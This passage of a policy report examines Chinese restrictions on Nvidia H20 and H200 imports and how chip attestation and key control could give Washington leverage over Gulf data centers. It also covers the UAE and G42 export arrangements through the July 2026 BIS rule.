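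The dispute then moved to the H200, a considerably more powerful chip than the H20. President Trump cleared sales of the H200 in December 2025, and in January 2026 BIS began to consider licenses case by case. Press reports that month suggested that Beijing had also approved some purchases. By July the Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, but Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that the quantity of chips that had reached mainland China and Hong Kong was "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

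State media had already begun to present Nvidia as dispensable. When Nvidia restarted H200 production for China in March, the *Global Times*, a state newspaper, ran a headline quoting an analyst's view that the company's chips had gone from "essential" to "optional".

The first sizable deliveries came in August. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, although the United States had cleared each company for up to 100,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), a Reuters story that cites the Financial Times. Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers grow, and regulators told them Hong Kong was acceptable. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, also reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay off the mainland.

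By early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters story. It also cited a July report in The Information that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. Officials were willing to let companies use H200s for training but wanted them to favor Chinese processors for inference.

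The figure of 600,000 may be too high. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. If that money had paid for the whole stockpile, each H200 would have cost $4,000. That price is implausible because Chinese companies were ordering a much weaker Nvidia card at almost $12,000 apiece. If Kessler was right, most of the chips can't have arrived before mid-July either. Nvidia may not yet have recorded all the sales as revenue, or the sources may have overestimated the stockpile. But even a stockpile a fifth as large would be several times the 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

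On November 17, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Beijing's import limits are an obvious reason, but pressure from Washington may have mattered as much. Huang had resigned the week before, facing allegations of an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, and Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, said that national security dynamics were "making major changes in our marketplace", as Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported.

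### Did Chinese buyers share the suspicion?

Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, the weaker card mentioned above, which complies with US export limits. *Nvidia blames "outdated" curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (Stan, 2026) valued the orders at $35 billion and reported that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of them. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* later reported $70 billion in orders, of which Nvidia could fill only 1 percent. These totals probably exaggerate demand, because buyers who expect to receive only a fraction of their order tend to order too much. Even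 so, companies that expected Nvidia to switch off their data centers seem unlikely to have placed such large orders.

Even some institutions close to the state may have ignored the warnings. In November a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about claims that Northwestern Polytechnical University, known for defense research, had bought several H200s. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, said she was "not aware of the specific situation" and criticized the United States for overstretching national security, according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026).

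This is better evidence about the buyers than about the government. A remote shutdown would be most likely in a military crisis, and a company competing to train its next model may reasonably ignore that risk, but the government has to consider what would happen if all its largest companies lost the use of their machines at once.

### Three explanations

Beijing may have been truly concerned about security, or it may have wanted to support its own chipmakers or gain something in negotiations with Washington. These motives are compatible, and different officials may have had different ones, but each fits different parts of the evidence.

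Security concerns best explain whom the authorities warned most strongly in August 2025, since ministries and defense contractors are the first places to remove a chip that might contain a kill switch. They also partly explain the distinction between training and inference, because a company can restart an interrupted training run, but its users notice at once when a chatbot or payment system stops. It is harder to explain on security grounds why Beijing would let companies keep tens of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong, because Nvidia could disable a chip there as easily as one in Shenzhen, and the owner would still be Chinese.

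The H200 is a particular problem for this explanation. Under the January rules, a laboratory in the United States has to test the chips before they go to China, which would give an American agency an unusually good opportunity to tamper with them. If Chinese officials had believed that the H20 was compromised, they should have been more worried about the H200. Yet they let at least 20,000 H200s into the mainland for two of China's most important technology companies.

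Support for domestic chips explains much more of what happened in 2026. Beijing allowed a limited number of H200s for training, where Chinese processors did not yet match them, and reserved the inference market for Chinese suppliers. Leaving the remaining chips in Hong Kong let companies use some foreign computing power without filling mainland data centers with Nvidia hardware. The Financial Times reported that Beijing aimed to help domestic chipmakers. The policy also hurt Chinese AI companies, which were short of computing power and paying three times the previous year's price for it, and a government would accept that only for a serious purpose.

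This explanation overlaps with a broader security concern about dependence on American processors. A new export rule can cut off the supply, and no hardware inspection can prevent that. In April 2025, for example, the United States stopped H20 sales to China without affecting the chips already there. Reuters attributed the import limits to Beijing's concern about this dependence. A government with that concern would support its own chipmakers even if it were certain that Nvidia's chips were secure.

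The bargaining explanation is most convincing on timing. The CAC summoned Nvidia days after US and Chinese negotiators met in Stockholm and about two weeks after Washington lifted its block on the H20. The chip had been on sale since 2023, so officials could have asked questions much earlier. Chen thought the summons was mainly a political signal to a domestic audience, but that China was also presenting itself as an "assertive buyer" that could walk away. A summons suits this purpose because it alarms a company without committing the regulator to a penalty.

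But bargaining does not explain the next sixteen months well, because Beijing also restricted the much better chip that the United States went on to offer. China may have wanted still more, such as access to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, but the reports on the import limits mention no such demand. Support for domestic chips and fear of depending on American supply therefore best explain the policy as a whole. The backdoor accusation probably reflected a real worry in the security agencies, and it also gave the government a respectable public justification for limits it had other reasons to impose.

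### If Washington adopts or drops a tracking mandate

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Main motive | If the US drops the mandate | If the US adopts it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of hidden or future controls | Some relief for private buyers; government users still avoid Nvidia | Wider bans, and demands for chips or firmware without the feature |
| Support for domestic chips | Little change; imports depend on how good and how plentiful Chinese chips are | Little change in volume, but a better public justification for the limits |
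| Bargaining | Beijing relaxes its limits in return, or asks for another concession | Beijing tightens them and offers to relax them for a price |

If the second row is mostly right, Washington would gain few Chinese sales by dropping location checks. That weakens one version of Nvidia's argument about trust, at least for China, where the government limited purchases before any mandate existed. But the proposal alone gave the CAC its first ground for the summons, so some of the damage to Nvidia's reputation came from the debate rather than from any chip feature.

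Nvidia's decision to require foreign cloud companies to run location checks will test these predictions on a small scale. The first Chinese coverage was calm. 凤凰网's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026), a technology report on a Chinese news portal, told readers not to mistake Fleet Intelligence for a built-in GPS locator or a remote shutdown system. It drew a more careful distinction than the CAC did in 2025, though one article shows little about the regulator's views.

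The Chip Security Act would be a larger test of China's reaction to tracking, but the result would be hard to interpret. Congressional leaders plan to pass it in the same defense bill as new limits on chip sales to China, so if Chinese imports then fell, it would be hard to tell whether Beijing had rejected the tracking or Washington had cut off the supply. The chips in Hong Kong are more informative. They left the United States before any tracking law, so a government that mainly feared such a law should have wanted to import them while it could. Yet by early November, Beijing still had not approved large-scale imports.

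## How attestation and key control could give the US leverage over a Gulf data center

A Gulf government that buys Nvidia chips could worry about American control even if it does not fear the kind of hidden switch that China's regulator suspected in the H20. Nvidia's public documentation describes a security system in which American companies decide which machines count as trustworthy and which of those machines may unlock a protected AI model. These companies have key control, the power to decide which cryptographic keys to trust, revoke or release.

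Confidential computing runs work inside hardware-protected memory that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), it protects a model's weights (the numbers learned in training), users' prompts and the model's answers, both in memory and on the links between chips. An American developer has good reason to insist on it abroad, because anyone who copies the weights can run the model without permission.

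Nvidia does not seem to have built the feature with export controls in mind. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a newsletter explainer by elsiejang1, reports that Nvidia began the research around 2019 because one customer asked for it.

### From the chip's identity to the decryption key

The developer encrypts the weights and releases the decryption key only to machines that pass attestation. Nvidia's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* calls this "the point where the business agreement becomes enforceable". Nvidia publishes only an outline of what happens inside the chip, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed much of it by intercepting messages between an H100 and its software. For a data center in Abu Dhabi, the process would run roughly as follows:

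1. During manufacturing, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia chip. This step happens outside the United Arab Emirates (UAE), but only once, before delivery.
2. The verifier, a program that checks the GPU's evidence, collects a chain of five certificates that leads from the GPU up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own stored copy of the root, so a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. The trust comes from Nvidia's keys abroad, but the check needs no connection to them.
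3. As the GPU starts, it measures its firmware by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes. It mixes the measurements with its secret key to produce the key that will sign its report. All of this happens on the chip, though the chip runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, explain.
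4. As in a location check, the verifier sends a fresh random number. The GPU returns it in a signed report, here with 64 records of measurements. This step can stay inside the UAE unless the operator uses Nvidia's cloud verifier.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, Nvidia's list of fingerprints for known-good firmware and drivers. These come from an Nvidia service outside the UAE, although the verifier can use a stored copy.
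6. The verifier asks another Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates, including those that vouch for the reference values. This step also depends on Nvidia abroad, and the answer expires.
7. If everything passes, including a similar report from the server's Intel or AMD processor, a key broker sends the decryption key into the protected memory. The broker can be in Abu Dhabi, but the developer in the United States decides which machines qualify.

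Nvidia can deny attestation to a customer as well as to a chip. It warned in a notice that from August 15, 2025, anyone querying its attestation services without an account key would face limits that significantly slowed the service. Commercial use also requires a paid license under Nvidia's *Product-Specific Terms for NVIDIA Confidential Computing* (2026). A page on the wiki of the IETF, an internet standards body, nevertheless describes the reference values as a public service.

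Outsiders can inspect only part of the system because most of the GPU's security firmware is closed. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 fields still returned values, and no public document explains what they all do. These fields are only 0.02 percent of the total and are no sign of a backdoor, but an Emirati buyer has to rely on Nvidia to explain them.

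### Four ways to interrupt the Abu Dhabi data center

Suppose an Emirati operator has 1,000 servers in Abu Dhabi with eight GPUs each. Half the servers run an American developer's model, whose weights stay encrypted until the chips attest. The other half run without attestation and use an open-weight model, which anyone can download. The key manager is inside the data center, as in Nvidia's published flow, but the developer writes its rules and can disable the key remotely.

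| Event | What stops | What keeps running | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer withholds the key | New starts and restarts of the American model | Copies of it already running, and the open-weight model | At each server's next restart |
| Nvidia revokes the GPUs' certificates | New starts and restarts of the American model on those GPUs | The same | At the next restart after the stored revocation answer expires, probably within a day |
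| Nvidia stops signing firmware | Security fixes and support for newer software | Both models, on the current firmware | Months, or sooner if the developer insists on newer firmware |
| Someone cuts the link to the US | New starts and restarts of the American model | Copies already running, and the open-weight model | Probably within a day, or at once if the key manager is in the US |

A running copy of the model keeps working after its key is disabled because its weights are already decrypted in the GPU's memory. According to Nvidia's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*, disabling a key takes effect when the machine starts. If the operator restarted each server once a month in rotation, it would lose about 17 of the 500 servers a day, or nearly a quarter in the first week and all of them by the end of the month. It could postpone the restarts, but it would have to postpone security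 patches too, and it would still lose any server that crashed.

Even a driver shutdown could force a restart. The *NVIDIA Secure AI Operations Guide* (2025) warns that in confidential mode a shutdown destroys the keys protecting traffic between the processor and GPU, and that the GPU needs a full reset before new keys can be set up. According to Nvidia's *Operations and Failure Handling*, the operator may relaunch the protected machine in an emergency, but that does not entitle the operator to the key.

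The developer could also make the cutoff much faster. It builds the guest image, the package of software that runs inside the protected memory, and could program it to stop unless it received fresh approval every hour. Nvidia's *Reference Implementations* describes a setup, using software from the security company Fortanix, in which operators already monitor repeated attestation "heartbeats". An operator who wants to know how long its service would last without new approvals should therefore ask to review the guest image as well as the GPU.

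Revocation takes effect the next time the verifier requests the certificate's status. The sample response in Nvidia's *API Documentation*, from September 2024, was valid for 24 hours, and Nvidia's *OCSP Client* does not store a response past its expiry. If Nvidia revoked a certificate shared by a whole GPU model, identical chips in Virginia would fail verification too. To target only the Abu Dhabi data center, Nvidia would have to revoke certificates for 4,000 individual GPUs. It could probably identify them, because its contract terms allow it to collect each GPU's identity and the customer's IP address.

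Most revocations are presumably routine. If Nvidia revokes a driver or firmware version, users can switch to one it has not revoked, according to its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. Nvidia can also place a certificate on hold, a status that an issuer can later lift. The verifier's results, listed in *GPU Claims*, then include a warning. A government might favor a hold as a warning before it does anything harder to reverse.

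A halt to firmware signing would do the least damage at first, because the current version's signature would remain valid and the GPUs would still start. As the firmware aged, the developer might stop releasing its key to outdated machines. Even an operator with access to updates needs the developer's cooperation, because Nvidia's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires new reference values after a firmware or driver update before key release resumes.

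The verifier cannot distinguish a cut cable from a government order to disconnect, because either one stops it from getting fresh data. Nvidia's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires attestation to "fail closed" when the data has expired, so missing information has the same effect as a refusal. Copies already running could still serve users inside the UAE.

### Losing a model and losing the chips

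None of these events disables a GPU. The verifier, not the chip, checks whether a certificate has been revoked, and Gu and colleagues report that the user can choose whether to mark the GPU as ready for work after seeing the result. The operator could still run its own models on the 4,000 GPUs that had run the American model, either by accepting the GPUs even if Nvidia had revoked their certificates or by turning confidential computing off.

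The operator might switch models in days if it already had the other model's weights. A hospital that had built its patient-records software around the American model would need longer to test a replacement. The operator would lose the use of the chips themselves only if it installed firmware that stopped them from running or if they had a kill switch.

An export condition could change this by requiring every workload to run under attestation. Revoking a chip's certificate would then make it unlawful for the operator to use the chip, or impossible if the firmware enforced the rule.

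The operator has some power over the developer too. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the operator can switch off the machines, block the network or refuse to launch the model, and that confidential computing does not protect against physical attack. Gu and colleagues consider opening a GPU and probing its memory to be difficult, with a high risk of destroying the chip, but a government that controlled the building could try many times. If a developer cut off Abu Dhabi, decrypted weights would remain on every server still running.

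### The argument for remote leverage

An Emirati official could conclude from all this that Washington has remote leverage, meaning that it can impose a cost on the data center from afar by cutting off a service or threatening to. That conclusion needs five premises, and there is an objection to each:

1. American companies control the trust decision. Nvidia decides which chips and firmware count as genuine, and the developer decides who gets the key. But these decisions bind only workloads whose owners ask for attestation, and the operator can set its own policy for its own models.
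2. The decision can stop something the operator needs. It can stop the American model in this example, but running copies would probably last for days or weeks, and an operator with a good substitute might lose some quality without losing the service.
3. The US government can compel the companies. That depends on what it orders them to do, because the law makes some orders much easier than others.
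4. The companies can single out one data center. The developer can do this easily by disabling one customer's key. Nvidia would have to revoke thousands of certificates, and might hit chips that had since moved to another owner.
5. Washington would be willing to do it. Other foreign customers would notice, and the American companies would lose revenue and perhaps their weights. But a threat can work without anyone carrying it out, and in a war or a serious dispute over China, Washington might accept those costs.

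The US government can legally forbid a company to do something more easily than it can order the company to do something new. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat, prohibit American companies from dealing with foreign parties. Export controls can have a similar effect. When the Commerce Department put Huawei on its list of restricted companies in May 2019, American firms needed a license to supply it with controlled technology, including software updates. The department then issued a temporary license that let existing Huawei phones keep receiving updates.

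The US government's power to order a company to act is less certain. In February 2016 the FBI obtained a court order requiring Apple to write and sign software that would help unlock an attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court decided whether the order was lawful. An order requiring Nvidia to sign firmware that disabled chips in the UAE would raise much the same question.

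A prohibition would be enough for Washington to make the developer withhold a key or to stop Nvidia from supplying firmware. Washington would not have to order Nvidia to revoke the certificates of the operator's GPUs, because Nvidia could get almost the same result by declining to answer queries about them. Each query identifies the certificate, so the operator could not hide by routing queries through another country. Because the verifier treats a missing answer as a failure, an order to stop serving that one customer would keep the American model from restarting.

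The companies could challenge such an order in court, which might delay a cutoff. However, American judges tend to defer to the president on national security, and a company that depends on export licenses may not want to sue. The case for US leverage is therefore strong for the protected model but much weaker for the chips, since the operator would have to install the firmware that disabled them.

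### Designs that share control

The simplest change is to run the verifier inside the data center instead of sending the GPU's report to Nvidia's cloud. This gives the operator only limited independence, because Nvidia's local verifier, described in *Attestation using Local Verifier*, still relies on Nvidia for reference values and revocation answers, as does Intel's. A local verifier protects the operator only if Nvidia's cloud verifier fails or Nvidia cuts off access to it.

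In exchange, the US would give up some confidence in the result. Nvidia labels its cloud service "most secure" in *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*. An operator that runs its own verifier could alter it to approve a tampered machine. The developer could guard against this by running the verifier in protected memory that it has checked separately, so the loss of confidence need not be large.

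Using stored reference values weakens security even less. A fingerprint that was good last month is still good unless someone has since found a flaw in that firmware. Nvidia already sells a product, Trust Outpost, that keeps reference values and revocation answers on site. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* recommends it for places with strict data rules or no outside connection. But the customer needs an agreement with Nvidia and, according to *Trust Outpost (Optional)*, a subscription, so it still needs Nvidia's consent to run attestation on site this way.

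If Nvidia signed revocation answers that were valid for 30 days, a data center that stored them could keep restarting the American model through almost a month of disconnection. But a thief who had extracted a GPU's secret key could also keep using it for up to 30 days after Nvidia found out. Nvidia's terms require customers who store its data to tell their own users promptly about revocations, which helps honest users but does not stop a thief.

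If the operator held the decryption key, the developer would lose all its leverage, though Nvidia would keep its own if the model still required attestation. Encrypting the weights would also lose its main purpose, because the operator could copy them, run the model without limits or pass it to a Chinese company, and the US would have no technical means of stopping it. A developer might accept this for an older model but probably not for its best one. Letting the operator hold the keys to models it trained itself poses little risk to American security, because those models contain no American secrets.

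One compromise is to divide the key among the parties with a threshold scheme. Each party holds a share, and a set number of shares can rebuild the key, while fewer reveal nothing about it. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each party gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the key, but one point alone is consistent with every possible key.

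Suppose the developer, an Emirati agency and a neutral third party each hold one share, and any two shares are enough to release the key. The developer can no longer cut off the data center alone, but it also can't stop the other two from releasing the key. If all three shares were necessary, the developer would keep its veto, and the other two would each have one too. Any threshold that lets the developer block misuse alone also lets it block legitimate use.

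The parties could limit the damage by combining their shares only inside a machine that has passed attestation. If the other two outvoted the developer, it would lose control over whether the model ran, but its weights would stay secret. The US would give up a veto over who uses the model. The American developer would lose some of its leverage, but Nvidia would keep its own because the data center would still depend on its certificates.

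Guaranteed notice would address the buyer's fear of a sudden cutoff. Nvidia's lifecycle rules already require anyone who disables key release in an emergency to record who did it, why, what it affected and how recovery is approved, but this record doesn't give the operator time to prepare. A contract could require 90 days' notice before a cutoff for political reasons, while allowing immediate revocation if someone steals a key or tampers with a chip. The US would give up speed and surprise, and an operator secretly helping China would have three months to finish its work. The two sides would also need someone they both trusted to decide whether a cutoff was political or a response to theft or tampering.

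A promise from Nvidia or the developer would not bind the US government, which could prohibit the company from honoring it. The guarantee would be stronger if the US government also signed it, and stronger still if the system enforced it. For example, revocation responses could remain valid for 90 days, and the key manager could be in Abu Dhabi, with the same delay on any change by the developer. The operator could then restart the model during the notice period even if the US government reversed its position, but stolen chips would also remain usable for those 90 days.

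The operator can also reduce its exposure without anyone's permission. It can keep an open-weight model ready on site, test its most important services on that model every few months, and avoid restarting all its protected servers in the same week. These precautions would not reduce US security, and they would make the threat of withholding a key much less serious.

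## What Gulf buyers have objected to and accepted

There is little public evidence that Gulf buyers object to attestation itself, even though American companies' control of cryptographic keys could let Washington stop a protected model from running in Abu Dhabi. Emirati officials and executives have complained in some detail about US export policy, mostly about how Washington classifies their country, how often the rules change and what compliance costs. The UAE's leading AI company, G42, has even offered to let American officials see where its chips are and how it uses them.

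### What Emiratis have said and what analysts infer

The fullest account is CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, by a Washington think tank whose researchers visited the UAE in late 2024. They interviewed senior officials, as well as executives at G42, whose chair, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. One official accepted that the United States has a right to restrict a technology with military uses. The complaints were about how it does so:

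- The Commerce Department then put the UAE in Country Group D:4, along with Saudi Arabia, Pakistan and Yemen. An official called this unfair and objected to being "grouped with our crazy neighbors".
- Another official said that constantly changing requirements made real cooperation nearly impossible: "as a partner we need stability".
- A G42 executive said that compliance had made the company's costs too high and that it was losing customers to less strict competitors. The executive wanted Washington to apply the same requirements to companies everywhere.

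None of these is an objection to a location check or to Nvidia's control of keys. But the UAE was trying to get chips at the time, and its embassy had helped arrange some of the meetings. People who need an export license have good reason not to voice worries about American control, so their silence is weak evidence that they accept it comfortably.

The closest thing to a complaint about remote leverage concerns data. The Cloud Act of 2018 requires American technology companies to hand over customer information in criminal investigations, even if they store it abroad. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reports that the UAE and other countries saw this as eroding their data sovereignty. The article summarizes this view without quoting an official, and the concern is access to data rather than remote shutdown of machines. Confidential computing could even ease the concern,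 because it prevents a cloud company from reading customers' data and therefore from handing it over.

Officials have also spoken of sovereignty in general terms. At a meeting in Washington in March 2026, the Emirati side said it wanted closer alignment with US technology and standards "while preserving the UAE's sovereign decision-making", according to a State Department statement reproduced in UAE Preferred's *US-UAE AI Acceleration Working Group deepens ironclad partnership*. The statement does not specify which decisions. In January 2026, Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister, said that every government should have "full sovereign control over its data, systems, and policies", as quoted in AAP's *G42 Introduces Digital Embassies and Greenshield to Make AI Sovereignty Portable*. Sharaf was promoting a G42 service that would let governments keep legal authority over work they run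 in other countries' data centers. He did not mention the risk that the service would be hard to sell if customers thought the US government could shut it off.

All of these statements are Emirati. Humain, Saudi Arabia's main AI company, later accepted American chips on public terms similar to G42's. The deal shows that Humain was willing to buy on those terms, but not what Saudi officials think of American control.

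Analysts have inferred more than officials have said. CSIS warned that the UAE might be hedging between the United States and China. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites a further investment by the Abu Dhabi firm MGX in a Paris data center built around the French AI company Mistral as a sign of interest in alternatives to both countries. Yousef Al Otaiba, the Emirati ambassador to Washington, denies this in the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*: "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away." The French investment is consistent with both a fear of American leverage and an ordinary wish to make money in Europe.

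Microsoft officials told CSIS that if Washington approved the company's chip exports, they could "lock" the UAE into American technology, because switching to other systems would be so expensive. This gives Gulf buyers a better reason to worry than any Emirati has voiced. The CSIS researchers were skeptical of Microsoft's claim, since a company as rich as G42 could hire enough engineers to switch. G42 also buys chips from Cerebras and Qualcomm, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia but not on Washington, because US export controls cover both companies' products.

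### Microsoft's terms for G42

G42 made its first big concession before Microsoft invested. In November 2023 it sold its stakes in ByteDance and two other Chinese technology companies, according to a representative who spoke to CSIS. The next month its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that G42 could not work with both sides (Confino, 2023). G42 also removed Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, from its data centers. One representative valued the equipment at $1.7 billion to $2 billion, though another admitted that a sizable part of it had already lost much of its value.

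Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024. The two companies also announced an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they developed in consultation with the US and UAE governments. The UAE Embassy says the agreement sets binding standards for cybersecurity, export controls, data protection and responsible AI. According to press reports cited by CSIS, G42 may not use Microsoft's services or AI chips for surveillance and must get Microsoft's permission before sharing the technology with other governments or militaries. Contractors for the US Defense Department test Microsoft-operated data centers for weaknesses that China could exploit. In late 2024, Washington reportedly approved exports of H100s to one of these sites.

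These terms are demanding because they limit how G42 may use the technology and whom it may share it with. None of the reported terms requires a kill switch in the chips, but Microsoft has little need for one at a site it runs, because it can shut down the machines itself.

How far the UAE broke with China is less clear. The state-owned telecoms company e&, which owned 40 percent of the company developing Microsoft's data centers in the UAE, kept working with Huawei. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that G42's Chinese investments had gone to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi firm overseen by Sheikh Tahnoun, and CSIS thought the transfer looked more like a reorganization than a true divestment. The removal of Huawei's equipment is easier to believe, because Microsoft officials said their own staff had watched it happen.

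### The 35,000-chip authorizations

G42 was still struggling to get chips of its own more than a year later. In October 2025 the United States cleared exports to the UAE, but only for American companies such as Oracle. On November 19 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300s each. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and says BIS will carry out ongoing checks.

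The statement does not spell out the requirements, so outsiders cannot tell whether G42 and Humain had to accept location checks or attestation. Both companies did accept continuing American supervision. In January 2026 the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* urged the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data center operators would know what to build.

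The number of chips was small compared with the companies' plans. The Middle East Institute estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes about 500,000 chips, so 35,000 would provide about 70 megawatts. Stargate UAE, the cluster G42 is building for OpenAI, is 14 times as large. According to Just Security, G42 had earlier sought 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had talked of 600,000 over three years. Delivery was slow too. Humain had some of its chips by December, but G42 seems to have waited until May 2026. *Pax Silica and the UAE-US Partnerships Turning AI Ambition into Reality* (Almheiri, 2026) reports that a shipment of advanced American chips reached the UAE that month, and Just Security reports that G42 had received only a "first batch" before July. The small number of chips and the slow delivery gave G42 a strong incentive to offer Washington more.

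### What G42 offered to show Washington

G42 keeps American chips in what it calls its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security rules and systems developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. Under these rules, G42 screens staff, restricts access, logs activity and separates regulated work from other work. A May 2025 description by UAE Preferred also lists regular audits, outside validation and "active oversight by both governments".

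Semafor reports that G42 does not let Chinese nationals work at its data centers, and that it keeps the computing equipment physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems so that an intruder cannot reach the servers through them. G42 also watches for changes in computing use that might mean a customer is training a model large enough to raise national security concerns. In Semafor's assessment, G42 had few improvements left to advertise because its protocols already met industry standards.

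In February 2026 G42 announced plans for a "Common Operating Picture" that would give continuous information on the location, control and authorized use of its American chips. G42 said it would verify where the chips were and use cryptography to track computing down to individual tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This would go well beyond the location check in the Chip Security Act. G42 did not say whether it would only count tokens, which would show how busy a customer is, or record the tokens themselves, which would be more intrusive because it would reveal the customer's conversations.

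Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised the plan before a House committee the next day. He said it could give American policymakers "total transparency" about whether anyone was using G42's clusters improperly (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He also stressed that the plan was voluntary.

It is hard to tell how much of the system exists. In April the State Department said G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" it. On July 1 Almheiri, the UAE's commercial attaché in Washington, wrote as if it were already running, but the UAE Embassy calls it a pilot. G42 has probably built only part of it, if any.

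As publicly described, the system would let American officials see what the chips are doing but not stop them. G42 would run it, and officials who objected to what they saw would have to respond through export licenses or diplomacy. This arrangement fits the Emirati wish to keep "sovereign decision-making". It also resembles Nvidia's position in 2025, when the company accepted monitoring as long as the customer chose it. But G42 was not choosing freely, because it made the offer while waiting for chips and hoping for more.

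### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, BIS gave the UAE the better classification it wanted. It moved the country out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which carry restrictions tied to chemical, biological and missile technology, and into A:5, which includes longstanding NATO allies. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) gives the full text.

Under the new status, an exporter still needs a license to ship AI chips to the country unless the company receiving them and every end user are on a list of approved entities.

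| Recipient in the UAE | Can it get AI chips without a license? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | Approval expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
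| MGX | No | BIS intends to review license applications favorably |
| Other companies | No | They can ask to join the list, and the commerce secretary must decide within 30 days |

The government agencies and American companies, but not G42 and Core42, can also receive many other sensitive goods, including some military items, under a license exception called Strategic Trade Authorization. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's guide, stresses that the rule does not generally ease exports of AI chips to the UAE. That is true for companies not on the list, but the list includes most of the country's likely large buyers.

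The rule requires no hardware controls. It does not mention location checks, attestation or remote shutdown, and it does not make G42's Regulated Technology Environment a condition of approval. BIS still restricts exports for particular uses and users, and it keeps an export control officer in the UAE. After the rule came out, G42 said it remained committed to "maintaining rigorous safeguards", but for new shipments without a license, those safeguards now depend largely on G42 keeping that promise.

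G42 has a good reason to keep that promise until at least April. According to the rule's introduction, if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, they will have to apply to stay on the list, and BIS considers an applicant's compliance record. The binding text is stricter. Approval ends automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise, so becoming U.S. companies might not be enough on its own.

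If their approval lapsed, G42 and Core42 would need licenses for new chips. This gives Washington leverage over their supply but no power to disable the chips already in their data centers.

Morgan Lewis points out that BIS did not define "become U.S. companies". It could mean registering in the United States, moving the headquarters there or selling a majority of the shares to Americans. According to Just Security, Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors". That would be a far larger concession than a location check for a government worried about sovereignty. American courts and officials could give G42 orders directly, and the Cloud Act might cover the data it holds in Abu Dhabi.

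If Nvidia counts Core42 among the foreign neoclouds that must run Fleet Intelligence, Core42 will still have to accept location checks from Nvidia, even though BIS did not ask for them.

### Did the United States get enough in return?

BIS justified the rule by citing the UAE's military cooperation, its support in the war with Iran, its export controls and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States. Just Security argues that Washington nevertheless received little for a very large concession. The UAE made no apparent new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. The article also notes that Sheikh Tahnoun had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff.

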